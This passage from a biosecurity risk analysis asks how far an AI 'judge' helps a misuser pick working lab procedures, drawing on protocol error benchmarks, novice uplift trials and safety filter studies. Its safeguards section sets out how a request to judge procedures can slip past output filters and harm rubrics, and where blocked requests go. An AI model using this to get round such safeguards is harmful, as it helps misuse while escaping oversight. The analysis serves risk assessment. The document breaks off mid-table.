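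Feedback from a judge without the source can also make answers worse. In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, answers that a model revised in response to such a judge's comments were less accurate than the originals. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance. But they reported the failures openly, and the benefit of seeing the source is large enough that it probably does not depend on their theory.

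### Length, style and a confident tone

Without a way to check an answer, a judge may reward how well it reads. On the vinegar question, a tidy answer that confidently states a pH of 1.0 might score higher than a hesitant one that arrives at 2.9. Li, Li and colleagues describe healthcare studies in which judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, and mistook clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for professional credibility. When judges rated clinical summaries, a simple automatic measure of text similarity sometimes tracked the experts' scores more closely than the judges' scores did.

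Little is known about how much these preferences distort judgments in specialised fields. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, one tested whether the judge favoured longer answers, three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, and none tested the effect of formatting. Asking the judge again would not reveal these preferences, because it can prefer the same polished answer every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

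The idealised ranking model can illustrate how much a preference for polished writing might reduce a judge's accuracy. Suppose quality and polish vary independently among the candidates, and the judge's score is a weighted sum of the two. If both count equally, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.7. If polish counts 1.7 times as much as quality, the correlation falls to 0.5. In the earlier example, where the best tenth of candidates work, this drop would lower the chance that the top-ranked of 20 works from about 51% to 35%. The effect may be smaller when all the candidates come from one model, since their style will tend to be similar. It could be larger when they come from several models, because the judge may then favour one model's answers for their polish even when another's are better.

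## How well models find mistakes in laboratory procedures

Someone who wants a procedure for misuse needs a judge model that can tell whether it would work. This is harder to tell from the text than whether a pH is right, because one wrong step can ruin the procedure, and a step that is sensible in itself can be wrong at that point in the sequence. For example, when growing a large sugar crystal, stirring helps the sugar dissolve in water, but stirring again once the crystal has begun to grow will spoil it. The judge has to keep track of the state of the mixture after each step.

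Different procedures can also work equally well. For example, one grower may hang the seed crystal from a thread while another rests it on the bottom of a dish. Without seeing the crystal, the judge has to distinguish harmless departures from the textbook from real faults, or it will reject sound candidates or accept faulty ones.

Ambiguity in ordinary wording also makes mistakes harder to find. *EXACT2* (2014), a paper on turning biomedical protocols (written laboratory procedures) into a form computers can process, points out that "overnight" means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others. *Biocoder* (2010), which presents a programming language for protocols, describes a protocol for extracting DNA from plants that told the reader to repeat part of the work but not where to start again. In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, most chose a different step from the one the author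 meant. A judge that reads only the text would also have had to guess.

### Finding one mistake among harmless changes

BioLP-bench, published in 2024, tests whether models can find a mistake that would make an experiment fail. Its protocols cover 11 common biological techniques. They also contain changes that would not affect the result, so a model can't score well by objecting to anything unusual. The model describes the mistake in its own words, and another model grades the answer.

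Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for Meta's own programming model and three open-weight models from 2025. The best of the four found 25.0% of the mistakes and the worst 12.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored higher, at 36%, and the graduate students who supplied the human baseline scored 38%. The newest score on LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page, which collects published results, is 37.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI reported that score for its own model, and the page lists no verified results. The students' score suggests that people with laboratory training also miss most of these mistakes when they can only read the procedures.

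Scores depend heavily on the form of the test. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection, also uses faulty protocols but offers a choice of answers. Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, notes that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. The models were nearly level on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o found more than twice as many mistakes on BioLP-bench. Ivanov concludes that such tests may not measure what people think they measure. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, which let a model recognise a correction it would not have thought of, but which a misuser with a doubtful protocol would not have.

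### Sorting sound protocols from flawed ones

A judge choosing among candidates only has to reject flawed protocols and accept sound ones; it doesn't need to find the mistake. BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA don't measure how often a model rejects a sound protocol. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject sound protocols and how often they accept flawed ones. In October 2026 they tested models on 2,649 short protocols from public collections, 1,345 of them sound and 1,304 with at least one mistake. Each model saw the request and the whole protocol, but not the original version, and answered only whether the protocol contained a substantive error.

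Six general-purpose models judged 61–72% of the protocols correctly. A small model with 8 billion parameters scored 53%, hardly better than the 51% it would have scored by calling every protocol sound. A checker trained for the task scored 85%.

Each row of the table below shows results for one of the seven general-purpose models. The last column gives the precision, calculated with the earlier formula, for a set of candidates in which 20% are sound.

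| Accuracy in the test | Flawed protocols caught | Sound protocols wrongly flagged | Sound share of accepted protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 51% | 10% | 31% |
| 69% | 45% | 12% | 29% |
| 69% | 49% | 16% | 29% |
| 68% | 73% | 35% | 37% |
| 65% | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| 61% | 76% | 50% | 34% |
| 53% | 9% | 5% | 21% |

The three most accurate models would be less useful than the next three for picking a sound protocol from a large set. One of the first three catches 51% of flawed protocols and flags 10% of sound ones. Given 1,000 candidates, 200 of them sound, it would accept about 181 sound protocols and 395 flawed ones, so 31% of those it accepted would be sound. One of the next three catches 75% of flawed protocols and flags 43% of sound ones. From the same candidates, it would accept about 114 sound protocols and 198 flawed ones, so 37% would be sound.

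Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it counts both kinds of error equally, although rejecting a sound protocol is much less of a problem for a misuser than accepting a flawed one. The model with 65% accuracy accepts sound protocols at 2.3 times the rate it accepts flawed ones, compared with 1.8 times for the model with 72% accuracy, so the less accurate model's acceptances are more reliable whatever share of the candidates is sound. If one candidate in ten is sound, 20% of the protocols the less accurate model accepts are sound, compared with 17% for the other model. Both figures are a little below the 23% estimated earlier from shared errors.

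Which of the two models scores higher also depends on the test's mix of protocols, about half of which were sound. If only 20% had been sound, the model that scored 65% would have scored 72%, and the model that scored 72% would have scored 59%.

The more accurate model has an advantage when there are few candidates, because it is less likely to reject the only sound one. With a single candidate, the chance of getting a sound, accepted protocol is 18% for the 72% model and 11% for the 65% model. With five candidates, it is 31% for both. With 20, it is 31% for the 72% model and 37% for the 65% model. These figures again assume independent candidates and the same error rates for every request.

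If 37% of the accepted protocols were sound, a misuser would need an average of 2.7 trials to reach a sound one, compared with five if they picked at random. Nearly two in three of the accepted protocols would still fail.

Shao and colleagues also had the models judge single steps. The six larger general-purpose models caught 39–59% of the wrong steps and flagged 3–18% of the sound ones. Because 88.5% of the steps were sound, calling every step sound would have been right more often than four of those six models.

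These measured rates are worse than the ones invented for the ten-step crystal recipe. If one recipe in ten is good and each of the others has a single fault, 14–19% of accepted recipes are good under the measured rates, compared with 26% under the invented ones. The models' verdicts on whole protocols give a similar range, 15–21%, when one protocol in ten is good.

### What an inserted mistake leaves out

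Nearly all the flawed protocols in the test were made by inserting errors into sound ones with a language model's help. Such errors could be easier to notice than natural ones, because a swapped ingredient or temperature may not fit the rest of the protocol. But the flawed protocols could also be harder to catch, because only 32 of the 1,304 had more than one mistake. A poor candidate from a model that is bad at the task may have several, and each gives the judge another chance to reject it.

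The changes inserted into published protocols also don't come from false beliefs that the judge might share, whereas a model's mistakes can. The test may therefore overstate how well these models would catch mistakes in protocols that another model wrote.

The test probably understates what models can do in other ways too. None of the six models was its developer's strongest, and each had to reply with a single digit and no explanation. Some of their objections to "sound" protocols may also have been justified, because the label meant only that the annotations recorded no error, and nobody carried out the protocols to check. *Biocoder* reports three bugs and ambiguities in real protocols that were found just by rewriting them as programs.

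The protocols had at most seven steps. In a longer protocol, a mistake may depend on something many steps earlier, and there are more correct steps that the judge could wrongly flag.

### Mistakes that students made

In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared inserted mistakes with real ones. They made 2,000 flawed protocols by changing sound ones, and collected 259 that student teams had written for iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Experts found a mistake in each student protocol and wrote a correction. The models had to identify which of four types of mistake a protocol contained, then repair the protocol. Two language models scored each repair against the reference correction, giving full, half or no credit. The average score runs from 0 to 100.

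Students' real mistakes were somewhat harder for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to classify than inserted ones, but no harder to repair. It identified the correct type for 43.6% of the students' mistakes and 50.8% of the inserted ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four types. Its repairs scored 39.5 on the students' mistakes and 35.9 on the inserted ones. A system that Li, Zhou and colleagues built around the same model did better on both sets.

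Neither difference is large. With only 259 student protocols, the 95% confidence interval for the 43.6% runs from about 38% to 50%, which barely excludes the figure for inserted mistakes. A different mix of mistakes could also explain the gap, since the model's accuracy on inserted mistakes ranged from 37% for one type to 70% for another. On this evidence, tests with inserted mistakes are not badly misleading about mistakes people make, but they might be about mistakes language models make, which the study did not test.

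Mistakes in the real set may also be easier to find than those in everyday lab work, because the experts kept only protocols with one clear main mistake and a correction they could defend. This excluded subtle or disputable mistakes. Every protocol in both sets was flawed, so the study does not show how often the models would object to a sound one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues used the inserted mistakes to test seven general-purpose models, some of them stronger than those in the yes-or-no test. The table gives the range across the seven models and an example of each type of mistake from the sugar-crystal recipe.

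| Type of mistake | Crystal example | Type named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Nobody covers the jar | 65–80% | 26–39 |
| Wrong value or material | Too little sugar for the water | 45–79% | 29–61 |
| Steps that disagree | One litre of syrup made, two litres poured | 38–54% | 40–56 |
| Vague instruction | "Add some sugar" | 27–48% | 15–27 |

The high figures for missing steps can be consistent with the earlier suggestion that omissions are hard to notice, because a model that reports a missing step whenever it is unsure will be right about most missing steps. The study had no error-free protocols, which would have exposed that habit. The low repair scores support this reading, since models often said that something was missing but could not restore it correctly.

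The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended performance is as large for current models as it was for older ones. On 108 public multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, three of the seven models scored 80–83%, slightly above the 79% for human experts. The same three averaged only 35–43 out of 100 when repairing protocols without options. The two tests use different protocols and scoring, so the size of the drop is not exact, but a high ProtocolQA score is weak evidence that a model can repair a faulty protocol. *BioProBench* (2026), a much larger collection of protocol questions, also found that ten leading models often failed at precise step-by-step reasoning.

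### How much a perfect choice would add

A better judge can only choose from the answers it is given, so the quality of those answers limits how much it can help. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, give a rough idea of that limit for difficult laboratory work. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had changed for their own experiments, and turned the changes into 149 questions with expert-checked rubrics. The models had the published protocol and could search the web. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% of the available marks on average, and eight other models scored 34–47%.

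Each model attempted every question ten times, so Sivakumar and colleagues could take the best score on each question and average them. For Claude Opus 5, that average was about 75%, 16 points higher than a typical attempt. A judge that always picked the best attempt would gain those 16 points but not the remaining quarter of the marks, which even the best attempts missed. Depending on the model, perfect selection recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the marks that a typical attempt missed.

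These marks include credit for partly correct answers, so they don't show how many of the answers would have worked. The questions were also chosen to be hard, and no human experts took the test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large enough set of candidates must contain a complete answer. If every candidate has some fault, the misuser needs one repaired, and the repair scores above are low.

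According to *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* by Benchling, the laboratory-software company behind the benchmark, models gave answers that sounded sensible but missed how experiments behave. For example, they treated a sample as pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, or overlooked small changes in physical technique that can ruin the work. A judge that learned about laboratories from the same kind of text could easily miss the same things.

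Someone still has to carry out a protocol that passes every check on paper. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that, in a trial where novices worked in a physical laboratory, mid-2025 models gave them no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

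## How novices with several models performed in biology tasks

Two studies from February 2026 compared biology novices who had access to several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. One used written and programming tasks, and the other took place in a laboratory. Neither gave the novices a judge to rank the models' answers, so both measure how well people choose for themselves. The laboratory trial also gives some idea of how much can still go wrong after someone has chosen the right text.

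### Written and programming tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The study was a joint project of Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its eight sets of tasks covered subjects such as laboratory troubleshooting, molecular biology methods and programming for biology, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI access could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

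Ten people without a science or engineering background did all the question-and-answer tasks, alternating between having the models and only the internet. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, typically did one programming task each. Six of the eight sets therefore depend on the same ten people. Some of the ten may have been unusually good at using models, since a few participants had worked on testing models.

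In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the benefit was clearly large. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracy, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the mistake.

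Novices with models scored 27.7% on questions about virology troubleshooting, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. On a set about practical work with pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0% respectively. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but scored lower on molecular biology methods, with 25.3% compared with the experts' 32.5%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use language models.

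The models gave no clear advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups received the scientific paper the task was based on. This fits the finding by Kumar and colleagues that a judge does much better after seeing the right source, and it suggests that the models usually helped novices partly by helping them find one.

### Why models alone often did better

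On most task sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models to help them. It scored 49.2% on molecular biology methods, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on the LAB-Bench questions, compared with 42.2%. In its summary of the study, Scale AI concludes that risk depends on both what models can do and how effectively people work with them.

The best model is a demanding standard, though, because the researchers could identify it only after marking the answers. A novice who picked a model at random could expect the models' average score. On the pathogen questions that was 41.1%, almost exactly what the novices scored. The novices had up to an hour and a half per question with several models, but did about as well as if they had submitted a single answer from a random model.

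Novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% to its 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended tasks. But the study used only 18 of these questions, so 27.8% is about five right answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 51%. The researchers stopped using the set early because some participants found the full questions online.

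### How participants checked the answers

According to the study, 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. A language model produced both figures by reading the participants' written notes and labelling what they described. One mention was enough to count, so the 83.1% may include people who checked only one fact. The percentages match 64 and 40 cases out of 77. The study had fewer than 77 people, so some were probably counted more than once.

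In the notes, one participant found that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question, and did more research to find out which was right. Another participant got similar answers from the different models on a question from Humanity's Last Exam, and so did not feel stuck. Such agreement is weak evidence when models share mistakes, as the earlier studies of correlated errors found.

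Some participants used the models as informal judges. One asked a model to double-check answers about molecular biology, and another used models both to write answers and to check them. The measured scores therefore include any benefit from this checking. A trial of a more systematic judge would have to show an improvement over the checking people do without being told to.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have helped more by correcting errors than by explaining concepts or finding information. The evidence for this is thin. They estimate that access to models raised the rate of major corrections by 37 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. The notes recorded a major correction in only 17% of the cases with models. When asked how the models helped most, 12% of participants chose error detection.

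Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. On answers they rated 100, participants with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%. Models made people's confidence somewhat more accurate, but a person with models who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still have been wrong more than half the time. Most of the ratings from people with models were between 90 and 100, so the ratings could do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

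### Poor choices or shared mistakes

One possible explanation for these results is that the models often produced a right answer that participants failed to choose. If so, a good judge could have helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a version of this explanation because participants who deferred more to the models scored higher. Some participants may have replaced a model's right answer with a worse one of their own. Participants were also paid by the hour, with no reward for being right, so a misuser might choose more carefully.

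Alternatively, the models may have made the same mistakes, so that participants often had no right answer to choose. Suppose each of five models is right on 41% of questions, about the average for the pathogen set. If their mistakes are independent, at least one model is right on 93% of questions, and someone who always recognized a right answer could more than double the score. If all five are right on the same questions, that person would still score 41%. Someone who picks a model at random would average 41% in both cases, so the novices' 41.3% is compatible with either.

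The earlier measurements of shared errors suggest a result in between. If two models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the figure for three frontier judges, at least one of the two would be right on about 52% of the questions. A perfect judge would then gain about 11 points, and a real judge would gain less. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from a different kind of task.

The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not test a judge or measure how often at least one model was right. Participants had access to several models but did not have to ask each one the same question. The researchers have logs of most of the queries and could use them to count how often a right answer appeared and went unused. They could also give the same answers to a judge. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether groups of models can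 evaluate each other's outputs.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the trial that Active Site ran in a physical laboratory. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Participants worked without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks covered basic skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that does not cause disease.

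The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the models' effect precisely. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large drop and more than a doubling.

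The tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone had expected.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial ended. They estimate that a novice with AI models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate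 suggests a modest uplift but does not firmly establish one.

There were other signs that the models helped. 68.8% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% to 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

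*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that models may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies support this, although the fair comparison is between ratios of about 3.5 and 1.4, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The same review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can evaluate a model's answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the models' effect in the cell-growing task, but most of their participants were close to beginners, so the trial had little chance of detecting such a difference.

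### When novices had the right materials and used the wrong ones

People in the laboratory trial could consult several models at once, and they too had trouble telling good advice from bad. In a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next.

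In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 participants who had models as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the task | People with models |
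|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Had the right materials among those requested | 56 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

This is much like the selection gap, but with materials instead of written answers. The right materials were available to 93% of those who requested any, and 55% used them. The comparison is imperfect because participants could get the right item by requesting many, even if no model had recommended it. The models' advice was also often wrong, so some participants may never have received a correct answer for a judge to pick out.

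Of the 29 people who used the right materials and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even at that rate, about 35 of the 60 would have failed despite having the right instructions.

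### From the right text to a physical result

Some of what those people lacked is hard to put into writing. Growing cells requires clean handling and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach such skills better than text. The group with models also found them less useful in the last week than in the second. A judge that picks the best of 20 written procedures would not teach these hands-on skills.

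Hands-on skill is only part of the obstacle. Before the trial, the researchers expected cell growing to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Far fewer completed the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was deciding what to use. For some laboratory work, then, a better choice of text could matter more than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests.

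The person also has to interpret what happens. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In the trial, participants could submit their DNA samples for testing and learn within a day whether they needed to try again. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts. Someone intending misuse would have to arrange all of that in secret. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

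In other respects, the tasks may have been harder for participants than they would be for a misuser. Participants could work only during their sessions and could not ask another person for help. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so it is unclear how much participants would have gained from more practice with the models.

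When a project has several stages, a good judge is more valuable, but success is harder. Suppose a baker needs three recipes to decorate a cake, one of them for the sugar crystal, and carries out a good recipe correctly half the time. If a judge with 64% precision chooses the recipes, each part works 32% of the time, and all three work at the first attempt about 3% of the time. A perfect judge would raise that nearly fourfold, but only to about 13%. Repeating a failed part would improve the odds a good deal, provided the baker can tell which part failed.

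### What newer models may change

No published trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models in a physical laboratory. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and helped run the 2025 trial, reports that developers released four frontier models during it. Developers often have only days or weeks between training a model and releasing it, so METR proposes trials about twice a year to check the faster tests. It also notes that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and people's skill at using it. A weak result could therefore understate what a model can do for someone who has learned to use it well.

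Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task. The older models were also much less reliable when a question was badly worded, as novices' questions often are. These improvements make greater uplift plausible in a new trial, but correct advice from a model in a test doesn't show that a novice would succeed at the bench. A judge would also have less to add if the first answer is now usually right.

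Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026), which is unrelated to the LAB-Bench questions, gave five AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug discovery and genomics work where a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A judge could supply such a hint only if it noticed what the first model had missed. The tasks came from the researchers' own company, Gamow Labs. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

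Trained scientists seem to face a similar limit. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. These forecasters had overestimated the effect of models in the first trial, and a fivefold uplift is well above 2.62, the top of that trial's credible interval.

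## Whether safeguards on the judging model reduce the risk

Safeguards did little to hinder people in the two novice studies. Active Site switched off the developers' safety filters for its laboratory trial. In the study of written and programming tasks, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that these participants "reported little difficulty", which may be too strong, since some may not have mentioned refusals. The percentage matches 69 of 77 cases, and a total of 77 also fits the study's figures on checking answers, so it probably comes from the same automatic labelling of notes.

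The figure is also a poor guide to current models, because the models in the study date from 2025. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through. When SecureBio tested that model on the full set of pathogen questions from which the novices' questions came, it refused more than 90%.

### What each safeguard can see

A request to write a procedure is usually short, and any hazardous material appears in the model's answer. When someone asks a model to judge a procedure, the hazardous material is already in the input, and the answer may be a single word or number. If the crystal grower supplies 20 recipes and asks which will work, the model might reply only "number 7". The table shows the information available to each safeguard in the two cases.

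| Safeguard | Request to write a procedure | Request to judge a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A question about the subject | The full procedure, but the model has to recognise that a verdict is also a form of help |
| Input screening | A question about the subject | The full procedure |
| Output screening | The full procedure | Perhaps only the verdict |
| Account monitoring | Repeated questions about one subject | Many versions of one procedure |

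An input filter therefore has more material to examine in a judging request than in a writing request, while a filter that reads only the answer has much less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that reads the question and answer together, so it reads even a one-word verdict alongside the text it refers to. The paper also tests a probe of the model's internal activations as a first stage that takes little computation. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, a probe combined with a small classifier could outperform the small classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Defenders benefit from this independence, just as a misuser would benefit from a judge that did not share the writer's mistakes.

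These results don't show how well the filters handle judging requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* and its predecessor, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), measured harm by marking the model's answer against a rubric. A correct one-word verdict contains almost nothing to mark, so such a test could record it as harmless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar problem with its biology test, which partly scores answers by how much relevant detail they contain. To find out whether a judge helped, evaluators would need to measure how often its verdicts led to a better choice.

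SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the largest of these refusal tests, gave 52 models 542 prompts written by specialists. Refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the model. But the prompts were questions about biology, not requests to judge a text the user had supplied.

None of these tests measures how often models refuse to judge hazardous procedures, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured this. The nearest case comes from SecureBio's assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, where one of nine protein-design tasks required the model to rank eight designs. The model refused often on most of the nine tasks. However, it ranked the designs using another program's predictions, so the task is weak evidence about judging written procedures.

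Account monitoring can pick up patterns that a single request doesn't show. Someone who compares 20 candidates has to submit 20 versions of one procedure. A student comparing published methods does the same, so the pattern alone doesn't prove misuse, but the developer has a record to investigate and can suspend the account. That may deter a misuser who needs secrecy.

Developers can also change a safeguard after release. While SecureBio was preparing its study, Google added refusals to the Gemini 3.1 Pro API. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, and refusals of harmless ones did not rise. Over the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts. A risk assessment that relies on a refusal rate may therefore be out of date within weeks.

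A safeguard may send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5 is the configuration intended for general use of a model that Anthropic also released as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, when a biology filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. If Opus 5 answers, a misuser still has a judge, though a weaker one.

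### What a safeguard can take away

At most, a safeguard can force a misuser to use the best judge without effective safeguards, which is likely to be an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Monitoring, filters and bans depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every copy once the parameters are public. Refusal training stays with the model, but people with the parameters can often reverse it.

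Many open-weight models also answer readily without any changes. The most cautious one SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. In Meta's tests of biological knowledge and procedures, one of OpenAI's open-weight models refused only 3–4% of questions.

The value of a safeguard on the judge therefore depends on how much better the best protected judge is at the task than the best unprotected one. In the earlier crystal example, with one trial a week, the grower needed an average of 1.6 trials with a judge that accepts 5% of bad recipes and 4.4 with one that accepts 30%. A safeguard that forces the grower to use the more lenient judge delays them by nearly three weeks. If the best unprotected judge instead accepts only 10% of bad recipes, and as many good ones as the protected judge, the grower needs 2.1 trials. The safeguard then delays them by about half a week, although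 the protected judge would have saved them more than eight weeks compared with having no judge.

These rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a protected judge's accuracy alone isn't enough to measure how much its safeguards reduce the risk. People may also use protected and unprotected models together, so a developer can't assess the risk from its own model in isolation.

The comparison also depends on using the right version of the protected model. CAISI and AISI often test closed models (those with private parameters) with some safeguards switched off to find out what they can do. Those results show what someone misusing the model would gain if the safeguards failed completely. The public version may do much worse on sensitive questions. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on its index of biological capability than older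 models from the same family because developers have added refusals.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls this a generous definition of catching up. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

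Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. Only the first reason matters much for the risk considered here, because a misuser has no access to unreleased models.

| Source | Subject | Lag |
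|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

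The second row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

None of these figures is for biology or chemistry. AISI warns that its tests cover only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". It also says the lag cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened by the time of its newer tests. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations use different methods, so this is weak evidence that the lag has grown again.

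A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse the open-weight model is at a given task. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and three closed models on the same tests, and the table gives their scores in percent. The closed models had their filters switched off but kept their refusal training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
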